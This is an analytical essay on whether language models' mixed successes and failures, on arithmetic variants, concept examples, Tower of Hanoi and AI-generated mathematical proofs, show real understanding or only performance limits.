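In the 2025 study, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them. They didn't tell the models that these numbers were forces. In the published example, the number is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is 27.0 units from the sun. Anyone who suspected an inverse-square law could check it against the other known values and then work out the number at 25.6 units:

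2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × (27.0 / 25.6)² ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵

Most of the models' predictions were poor. All three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they lacked the ability to recognise when to apply it. The experiment covered only five solar systems per model, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

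## What partial reliability does and does not show

A model that can reproduce Newton's law but doesn't recognise when to apply it will solve some problems that depend on the law and fail others. Mixed results like this are common in language models, and people draw opposite conclusions from them.

One conclusion is that a model that fails on easy variants of a task never understood it. Someone who can add coconuts can add mangos, because the rule for addition has nothing to do with fruit. If changing the fruit changes a network's answer, the network was responding to the fruit, and its earlier right answers need another explanation, such as leaked test questions or heuristics that happened to work. On this argument, a few failures on easy problems outweigh thousands of successes, because many things besides understanding can produce a right answer, but it is hard to see how someone who understood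 the rule could get an easy case wrong.

The opposite conclusion is that a model must understand a task if it often succeeds on new cases. The sum of two ten-digit numbers could be any of about twenty billion numbers, so a network can't get most unseen sums right by guessing. Whatever produces its answers must agree with the rule for addition across an enormous range of cases. On this argument, the successes are stronger evidence than the failures, because little except a grasp of the rule could produce so many correct answers, whereas a failure could come from an odd format, a distracting detail or the length of a calculation.

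Each argument depends on a claim about what else could have produced the result. Neither claim is true in general, but researchers can often check whether one holds in a particular case.

### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, a system's underlying knowledge, and performance, its use of that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the difference with mistakes by native English speakers. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". People also get lost in long sentences with nested clauses because their working memory is limited, even though they know the grammar. But an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence in Mandarin.

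Performance can make a system look less capable than it is. Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies stared at them for longer, as if surprised.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, but this might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who grew up in a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

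Firestone wants researchers to treat machines the same way, by identifying the obstacle, removing it and testing again. Without the second test, anyone could excuse any failure as a performance problem.

High scores can mislead too. The network trained on shortest routes through Manhattan looked almost perfect until researchers forced it to take detours. Millière and Buckner call performance "defeasible" evidence of competence, meaning that further evidence can overturn an inference from either success or failure.

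A fair comparison also needs a realistic picture of people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's word for judging animals and machines against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, critics sometimes treat sensitivity to irrelevant content as proof that a model can't reason, although Lampinen and colleagues found the same sensitivity in people.

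### Two networks that score 90%

Suppose two networks take an arithmetic test with ten equally common types of problem. Network A has a general procedure that works for all ten types, but it makes a random error on one problem in ten. Network B solves nine types without error and has no method for the tenth. Both networks score 90%.

If Network A attempts each problem five times and we take the majority answer, at least three attempts have to be right. The chance of this is

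10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.99

Network B doesn't improve, because it fails every attempt at the type it lacks.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Majority of five attempts | 99% | 90% |
| Second attempt at problems it got wrong | 90% | 0% |
| Problems of the type that B lacks | 90% | 0% |

A test containing only the missing type separates the networks completely. But researchers first have to identify that type, and if it is rare, they may not notice it for a long time.

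A procedure that is 99% reliable at each step completes 100 steps without a slip only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the network corrects nine out of ten slips, it completes them without an uncorrected slip about 90% of the time. A network can therefore fail most long problems even though it has a procedure that rarely goes wrong at any one step, and learning to check its work could prevent most of these failures.

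The example leaves out the important fact that real slips can be systematic. People whom Studdiford and Lupyan retested on questions about everyday situations tended to repeat their mistakes. When GPT-4 made errors in decoding ciphers, it tended to produce likely sentences.

Suppose Network C has a general procedure too, but a distracting detail in 15% of the problems often leads it to a particular wrong answer. It gets 40% of these problems right and 99% of the others, so it also scores about 90%. Taking the majority of five attempts lowers its accuracy on the distracting problems to 32%, so this test doesn't distinguish it from Network B. But Network C gets 92% of the distracting problems right at least once in five attempts, and it would get almost all of them right without the distracting detail, while Network B would still fail on the type of problem it lacks.

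If repeated attempts improve the score, the network probably had a usable procedure. If they don't, the procedure may be missing or something may be interfering with it.

### Reworded arithmetic problems

Some of the best-known evidence that models can fail on easy variants comes from school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates and made 50 versions of each by filling in new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on large bills, and versions with a detail that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

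| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 38% | 18% |

New names and numbers made little difference to GPT-4o but lowered some smaller models' scores by several points, perhaps because the original problems had leaked into their training data. The irrelevant details lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

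Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models turn statements into operations without understanding them. The kiwi error suggests a heuristic of using every number, since in most school problems every number matters. But the models also doubled Friday's number and added the three days correctly, so the error doesn't rule out a general procedure. A pupil might make the same mistake by assuming that the teacher mentioned the small kiwis for a reason.

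If the models had only misunderstood what the test required, examples should have helped. But when the researchers showed models eight worked solutions to other problems with irrelevant details, Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Misunderstanding the test therefore does not fully explain the difficulty, at least for these small models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the variation between sets of reworded problems as a sign of fragile reasoning. They report that Ivanova and colleagues questioned the statistical significance of several of their findings. A simple calculation gives some support to this criticism. Gemma 2 9B got about 21% of the reworded problems wrong. If it had slipped at random at that rate, its scores on sets of 100 problems would have had a standard deviation of

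√(100 × 0.79 × 0.21) ≈ 4 points

The actual figure was 3 points, so the variation alone is no sign of anything worse than random slips.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a true reasoner wouldn't make random mistakes. If it can solve a problem, it should also solve every version that differs only in the names. They compare a true reasoner to a pupil who always answers the primary-school questions on a test correctly and always fails the secondary-school ones. This pupil is like Network B. Their standard excludes Network A by definition, although Network A has the more general procedure, and would probably exclude most people too.

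### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A person who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and write bad haikus for the same reason. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every likely misunderstanding.

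They call such a set of questions a keystone. Let f be a system's interpretation of a concept, which marks each possible definition or example as valid or invalid, and let f\* be the correct interpretation. A person who agrees with f\* on every question in the keystone S must have the correct interpretation. A language model has "potemkin understanding" if

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

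The term "Potemkin understanding" comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements with nothing behind their façades. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, passing a human exam doesn't show that they understand the subject.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When they had given a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They got about 28% of the classifications of examples wrong, which the researchers reported as a failure rate of 0.55 because they doubled the figure so that guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme,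 and then said that it didn't rhyme.

The researchers also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then separately asked them which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 2% of the time. Yet they failed similar shares of the tasks that asked for an example, 38% and 39% respectively. Models with similar failure rates can therefore have quite different problems. GPT-4o's judgements were inconsistent, while DeepSeek-R1's were mostly consistent but often wrong.

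Under the definition of potemkin understanding, a single wrong answer, even a slip, makes f differ from f\*, so Network A would have potemkin understanding of every type of problem on its test. People can also state a rule and misapply it, as when they explain how to recognise even numbers and then call 798 odd. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this with selected examples rather than human scores.

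Another of the study's results fits occasional slips better than missing concepts. The researchers required models to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept, then checked whether they could answer ten more questions correctly. The stricter requirement improved the results only modestly. If a model either had a concept or lacked it completely, a few correct classifications should have identified the concepts it had. But if it slips at random on 10% of questions, earlier successes don't predict later ones, and it will answer ten in a row correctly only 35% of the time. The study is good evidence that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use, but weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept.

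### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as temporary space. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves without changing the method.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time but failed with eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general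 problem-solving abilities.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. Each move in Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, so the full solution for 15 disks takes more than 300,000, while the models could write at most about 64,000 to 100,000. One model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. Another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that held three.

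Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the longest Hanoi ones in a revised version but kept their conclusion. In eight-disk Hanoi, models usually made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before they ran out of space. They also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The researchers suggest that River Crossing is less common on the web, which fits the view that models do best on familiar problems.

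Random slips might also explain a sudden failure, because the number of moves grows so fast. If every move has the same chance of being right, the chance of a perfect solution is as follows:

| Disks | Moves | 99% reliable per move | 99.9% reliable per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Neither column matches Claude's results. To solve the five-disk puzzle almost every time, Claude would need to get about 99.9% of its moves right. At that rate it should also have solved most eight-disk puzzles, but it didn't, so its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. It also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

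Shojaee and colleagues ruled out one source of random slips by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token. The model still failed with eight disks and did slightly worse than when it chose tokens with some randomness.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether models failed because the answers were too long. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, but it still struggled from about eight disks. This makes the length of a single answer a less likely explanation, although all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle still had to be right. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

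The same researchers found that Gemini reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The hardest solvable versions had only four or five pairs and a boat that held three. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-person boat, so the original study's failures on those puzzles are not evidence about the models' abilities. The failures on Tower of Hanoi were at least partly due to real limits in the models.

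The models probably knew the method for Tower of Hanoi, but they could not carry it out reliably over many moves. The programs they wrote are only moderate evidence that they knew it, because programs for this puzzle are common in training data. Still, giving them the algorithm didn't help, which suggests that finding a method was not the main obstacle. Whether this failure shows a lack of competence depends on which competence we mean. Someone can know how to do long multiplication and still be unable to multiply two 50-digit numbers without a mistake.

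### How newer models do

Much stronger models have since replaced all the models in these studies. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the company's newer models no longer have the weakness behind the Apple results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Older models' failures on school arithmetic are therefore poor evidence of what language models in general can do.

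GPT-6 Astra is still unreliable on some tasks. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each task took 100 steps and any error made the task fail, a model would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time to score 72.6%. A model could also get that score by always failing about a quarter of the tasks and completing the rest, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which kind of improvement is needed.

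### Finding the cause of an error

Researchers can sometimes look inside a model to see whether a general procedure was present when the model gave a wrong answer. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for such a procedure in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it arguments such as "All K are M. All M are T. Therefore, all K are" and compared its score for T, the right answer, with its score for M.

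Researchers found that the early layers favour M, because the model tends to repeat the first premise. Several attention heads then detect that M has appeared twice, and another head suppresses it. Later heads carry information about the remaining term to the end of the sentence, so the model ends up favouring T. The model did worse when the researchers replaced the outputs of the heads in this circuit with average values, but it could still complete the arguments when they did this to all the other heads instead.

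The circuit works for any letters and is also necessary when words replace them, but other heads then add what the model has learned about the world. This knowledge can interfere when a valid conclusion sounds false, such as that all pilots are blond, and the model then resembles Network C. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in larger models from other families, although the heads' contributions became more complicated with size.

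The procedure may be less general than it looks. Every argument in the task had a valid conclusion, so a rule that suppresses any repeated term could give the right answer without checking whether the conclusion follows. A better test would include invalid arguments, such as "All K are M. All T are M. Therefore, all K are T." Kim and colleagues conclude that the mechanism transfers between several forms of argument but does not consist of abstract logical principles.

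*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) lists steering a model's activations as one of several ways researchers have tried to reduce the influence of content. If steering makes a model judge arguments by their form without further training, the model probably already had a way of doing so. In the paper's own system, a language model translates each argument into logical notation and a separate program checks whether it is valid. Success with that method doesn't show that the language model could have checked the argument itself.

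Three kinds of evidence can distinguish a slip from a missing procedure: how answers vary across attempts, which changes to a problem cause errors, and whether correcting an internal state corrects the answer. Suppose a model answers 185 to the kiwi problem. If it usually answers 190 on other attempts, it probably slipped. If it always answers 185 but gets the problem right when the small kiwis aren't mentioned, it has a method that the detail disrupts. If it also fails on similar problems without irrelevant details, it may have no general method. Researchers could switch off the attention heads that pass the number five into the calculation. If the answer changed to 190, and the same intervention corrected other problems with irrelevant numbers, this would be strong evidence that the general procedure was intact.

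A failed intervention would show much less, because the researchers might have changed the wrong part of the network. Interventions also require access to the model's activations. Shojaee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on closed models through online services, where they could study the models' answers and some of their written reasoning, but not the computation behind them.

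## Whether having an internal model is enough for understanding

Suppose researchers could examine one of these closed models and found that it used an accurate internal model of its task to produce its answers. *Beyond World Models*, by Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science, argues that this would not show that the system understood the task, though many people would say it did. Gupta and Pruthi accept that AI systems might come to understand things, but reject the idea that human understanding consists in tracking objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They describe cases in which someone could do all of that and still miss the explanation.

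### Dominoes, proofs and atoms

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes. Each domino has a spring that stands it up again shortly after it falls, so signals can run along chains, split, join and loop. The chains are arranged to test whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes at the entrance and tips the first. The falling dominoes then test possible divisors one after another. If one divides 641, a signal runs down a chain called the divisor stretch. If none does, a signal runs down the prime stretch.

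With 641, the dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall. An observer who tracks every domino can explain that one stayed up because its neighbour did, and so on down the line. This is true, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime, which Gupta and Pruthi argue no amount of tracking will reveal.

The explanation that 641 is prime is better partly because it covers more cases. It also works for 643, and for a machine that runs the same test with water pipes, whereas the observer would have to track each of these from the beginning. But it is incomplete, because someone who knew only that 641 is prime couldn't say which dominoes would stay up, or what would happen if one jammed. A full explanation includes both the fact that 641 is prime and how the domino chains test for this.

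Another case is the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. Henri Poincaré wrote that most people want to know why the steps come in one order and not another, as well as whether each is correct. As long as the steps seem "engendered by caprice", these people don't think they have understood. Gupta and Pruthi's most striking example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For such a prime p, consider all the solutions in positive whole numbers of

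x² + 4yz = p

Zagier gives a rule that pairs off the solutions and always leaves exactly one without a partner, so the number of solutions is odd. A simpler rule pairs each solution with the one in which y and z have changed places. Since the number is odd, this rule must also leave at least one solution without a partner, and in that solution y = z. Then p = x² + (2y)². For p = 13, there are three solutions (x, y, z):

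| Rule | Pair | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Zagier's rule | (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| Swap y and z | (1, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |

The last solution gives 13 = 3² + 2². Anyone who knows some school algebra can check Zagier's rule, but checking it gives no hint of how he thought of it. Gupta and Pruthi cite the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, who lists things that a person who understands a proof can do. These include picking out the key step, explaining why it was natural to try, and outlining the whole strategy, but a record of valid steps doesn't supply any of these.

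The remaining case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory that electrons circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, and that an atom gives off light when an electron jumps to an inner orbit. A person can picture this perfectly and still wonder why anyone would propose it. Bohr wanted to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies, when the physics of the time predicted a continuous range. If only certain orbits are possible, then only certain jumps are, and each jump gives one frequency. Karl Popper held that someone who doesn't know the problem Bohr was trying to solve can't understand the theory as a solution to it.

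This example is less convincing as an objection to internal models, because it concerns understanding a theory rather than atoms. A network whose model of hydrogen included both the light and the orbits would represent the connection between them, even if it had no information about what puzzled physicists in 1913.

### Putting the explanation into the model

Gupta and Pruthi reject the reply that the models in these examples are simply too small, and that a network could represent the fact that 641 is prime as well as the positions of the dominoes. They argue that if a state can stand for anything, including mathematical properties, motives and historical background, then a defender of internal models can answer every objection by adding another state. They also think the reply is circular, since it amounts to saying that models capture understanding if we put understanding into the states.

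The complaint is fair against someone who adds states on paper, but less so against researchers who study real networks, because they can't give a network a new state by defining one. Suppose a network learned to predict which dominoes fall for different starting numbers. If it represents primality, a simple probe should be able to read whether a number is prime from the network's activations, even for numbers outside the training data. Changing the representation from "prime" to "not prime" should also make the network predict that the divisor stretch will fall. Either test could fail, so the claim that the network represents primality is falsifiable.

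Gupta and Pruthi are right that we learn little from being told a network has an internal model until we know what the model includes. Some of the abilities on Avigad's list also don't look much like states. For example, to explain why a step was natural, a person has to compare it with other steps and relate it to a goal. The small network that adds numbers by adding angles has a general method, which Beckmann and Queloz count as principled understanding, but researchers have found nothing in it that represents why the method gives the right sum. Whether this means the network doesn't understand addition depends on what understanding requires.

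### What different accounts require

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, a survey by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, set out the main possibilities. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of real measurements and gets 83% of test questions right. EQUATION uses the formula

d = ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It gets only 76% right, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who thinks that understanding consists of good test performance should conclude that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who treats test performance as evidence of something else can prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relationship between time and distance. These two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about which program understands.

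On *model-based* accounts, understanding depends on a system's internals, such as representations with the right structure. But that structure might have no effect on what the system does. We would hesitate to say that someone understood gravity if their brain encoded Newton's law but they kept misapplying it. On *ability-based* accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do, such as solving new problems or answering questions about what would happen if things were different. LOOK-UP need not count as understanding on these accounts, because it has no answer for a time that isn't in its table. But no finite set of tests can fully cover a general ability, so researchers may still have to look inside the system to judge how it will do on other problems.

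Either kind of account can add requirements, such as conscious experience or the right history. To see how history could matter, suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, and that conversations with another, very similar Alex would have left it in exactly the same internal state. We may still want to say that it understands only the Alex it has talked to.

The table applies these accounts to the Othello network that Li and colleagues trained on random games.

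| Account | What it requires | How the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | The right internal structure | Represents each position, but may not have learned the general rules |
| Ability-based | Good performance, including on new cases | Almost always chooses legal moves in new games, but can't explain them |
| With a history requirement | The right causal connection to the subject | Learned from records of legal games |
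| With an experience requirement | Relevant conscious experience | No evidence that it has any |

Gupta and Pruthi's examples mostly concern abilities to explain, which this network never had a chance to learn. Anyone who counts those abilities as part of understanding Othello will say the network doesn't understand the game. Chen and colleagues also allow for degrees of understanding. On one view they describe, a model that contains Newton's laws is deeper than one that contains only Kepler's, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. By this standard, an observer who only tracks the dominoes has a shallow understanding of the machine, and one who also knows what it computes has a deeper understanding.

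### Understanding and consciousness

Only the last of these requirements involves consciousness. A system with no conscious experience could have the right internal structure, abilities and history.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires the conscious experience of imagining something. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier discussions tended to dismiss the idea, but some recent philosophers think it may be right. For example, a person may know that the Sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn seems to give them a much better grasp of the difference. The experience itself may not be responsible for the improvement, because seeing the two objects also makes it easier to draw further conclusions, such as that about a hundred Earths would fit in a row across the Sun. A system that could draw all the same conclusions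 without imagining anything might understand the difference just as well.

The argument that understanding requires experience is stronger for feelings. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that her daughter hasn't felt it, even if she knows how to use the word. Chen and colleagues suggest that even here, experience might be the only way to acquire the right representation and still not be part of the understanding.

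The case that understanding requires conscious feeling is weak for prime numbers, because a person can know what makes 641 prime without having had any particular feeling. Mathematicians often describe a feeling of insight, but people can feel that they understand something when they don't. There is also no accepted way to measure experience, so even a long list of proved theorems can't settle whether a system understands primes for someone who, like Harnad, accepts that requirement.

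### What a new proof rules out

For everyone else, the most impressive evidence comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's Claude models. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains the hypothesis in terms of counting primes. If each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498. Under the hypothesis, the difference between the expected and actual counts up to any number n is never much more than √n.

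The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the theorem it proves is exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library, which experts had vetted, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume its conclusion as an extra axiom.

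Claude can't have retrieved this proof from its training data, because nobody had published one. Other results rule out a subtler kind of retrieval, where a model repeats what most experts believe. Computer scientists had long wanted to know the smallest exponent ω such that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. OpenAI's system proved that it is 9/4. McCoy and colleagues had found that older models were biased towards likely text, but this system reached an answer that most people who wrote about the problem would have thought unlikely. Bender's point that remixing text also produces novelty doesn't explain these results well, since remixing alone wouldn't make millions of consecutive steps valid.

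These proofs don't rule out search without insight. Lean rejects invalid steps, so a system can try many steps and keep those that pass. But Lean doesn't indicate whether a valid step helps prove the theorem. If a proof takes 100 steps and there are ten valid options at each one, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if a trillion of them ended in the theorem, a system that chose at random would need about 10⁸⁸ attempts to find one.

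Something must therefore guide the search towards promising steps. It could be a grasp of why an approach should work, or a huge stock of heuristics about which steps tend to succeed in similar proofs. The finished proof looks the same either way, so to tell which it was, researchers would have to test what else the system can do with the ideas in the proof, or look for those ideas in its activations.

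It also isn't obvious which system to test. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's comment that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that Alpöge contributed earlier. Chen and colleagues point out that understanding might belong to a combination of a model, its tools and a person, but not to any one of them.

### The reader's understanding and the system's

Some philosophers think a correct proof can still fail to solve a problem. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) responds to OpenAI's proof that a smooth flow can break down into a singularity under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It compares the answer "yes" to the 42 that a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything. OpenAI supplied a proof as well as an answer, but the paper distinguishes two senses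 of "proof". In the logical sense, a proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. In the intelligible sense, it also lets people grasp what makes the theorem true, explain it to others and use the ideas elsewhere.

De Toffoli and Duede argue that a genuine solution to a mathematical problem has to be both correct and intelligible. In the past, correct proofs were usually intelligible too, because nobody could write a long and complicated logical proof without grasping the main ideas. They think AI can now produce proofs that are correct but not intelligible. William Thurston had the opposite problem when he announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces with real insight but incomplete proofs, and critics warned that this could hold the field back.

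De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, extend the argument to Alpöge's proof. They add that an intelligible proof lets a mathematician check a theorem without trusting anyone else. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard making a similar complaint about the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Not all mathematicians put as much weight on knowing why a theorem holds. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, also wants to know why, but thinks that knowing a theorem is true can have enormous value even when the proof isn't illuminating.

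Buzzard's "we" refers to people, and readers' confusion is weak evidence about whether Claude grasped why the theorem is true. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) discusses Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, which other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand. If the proof is valid, as Cohn supposes for the sake of argument, then Mochizuki understands something that his readers don't. Readers can also understand a proof when its source doesn't, as when a photocopier prints one.

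In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) describes mathematicians as having been "telescope and astronomer in one". In this analogy, AI becomes the telescope and people remain the astronomers. The analogy may describe well how mathematicians will work, but it assumes that the AI system is only an instrument, so it can't be used to show that the system understands nothing.

De Toffoli and Duede's historical point bears more directly on whether the system understands. If a person could produce such a proof only by grasping the ideas, producing one was good evidence of understanding. They hold that this inference fails for AI. Someone who thinks these systems understand would reply that guiding a search through so many possibilities also takes some grasp of the ideas, and an unreadable proof doesn't show which side is right.

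AI proofs also don't have to stay unreadable. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, obtained with an unreleased Claude model. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if the values of such a polynomial vary by more than a fixed amount, at least one variable has a substantial influence, meaning that flipping it often changes the value noticeably. The proof shows that for a polynomial of degree d, some variable has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

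When Aaronson (2026) wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, he had not yet understood the proof himself, but other experts had, and four of them had already written an exposition. This shows that a proof found by AI can give people insight. The work of understanding the Riemann proof has only begun. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it, and Aaronson expects that reconstructing the ideas will probably take years.

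However, the exposition of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof doesn't establish that Claude understood the proof. People can explain why something works even when the process that produced it involved no understanding. For example, engineers can explain why a bird's wing produces lift, although natural selection shaped the wing without any understanding of lift.

### What mathematicians have noticed

First-hand reports give some evidence about the systems themselves. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist, had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, and in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages she sent him that night. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It used earlier work with no discussion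 of why known impossibility results didn't rule this out. But she also found in it a completely new code, a way of encoding information, built through a strange recursive construction that she called "alien craziness".

Moshkovitz then asked OpenAI's Astra model to state what one part of the construction achieves, and it did so by combining claims from across the paper. This is a modest example of an ability on Avigad's list, because the model had to separate the part's purpose from the details of how it worked, which the paper had failed to do.

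Idrissi, who often uses language models for research, reports a similar weakness in exposition. The models spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in a passing phrase. In the middle of otherwise sensible mathematics, they sometimes add an assumption without saying so or apply a theorem where it doesn't hold. Idrissi has also seen little sign that they can develop a theory over time or decide which results a paper should be organised around.

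If understanding a proof includes picking out its key step, these are failures of understanding. It is also possible that the models understand the proofs but explain them badly. Cohn thinks current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and that their messy proofs may contain new and important ideas. Many human mathematicians also explain their work badly. Moshkovitz's experience gives some support to the second possibility, since the model produced a clearer statement when she asked for one.

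Other mathematicians think that proving theorems was never the hardest part. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes a result that was easy to state and prove once the definitions were right. The difficulty was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts that would make it easy to express. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that Astra isn't "building new branches of mathematics". This is a real limit, similar to Wu's distinction between using a map and making one. But most professional mathematicians have never founded a branch either, and we don't conclude that they fail to understand the ones they work in.

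The length of a proof is a poor guide to how much insight went into it. A language model solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which people had tried to solve for 60 years. Physics World reports that people had started from Erdős's probabilistic framing, but the model took another route and proved the result in less than a page. That proof is hard to describe as the result of piling up special cases. The Riemann proof is enormous, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge made it long partly as a joke. Alpöge had said that the written version ran to 250,000 pages, then admitted that it was about 60,000 and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

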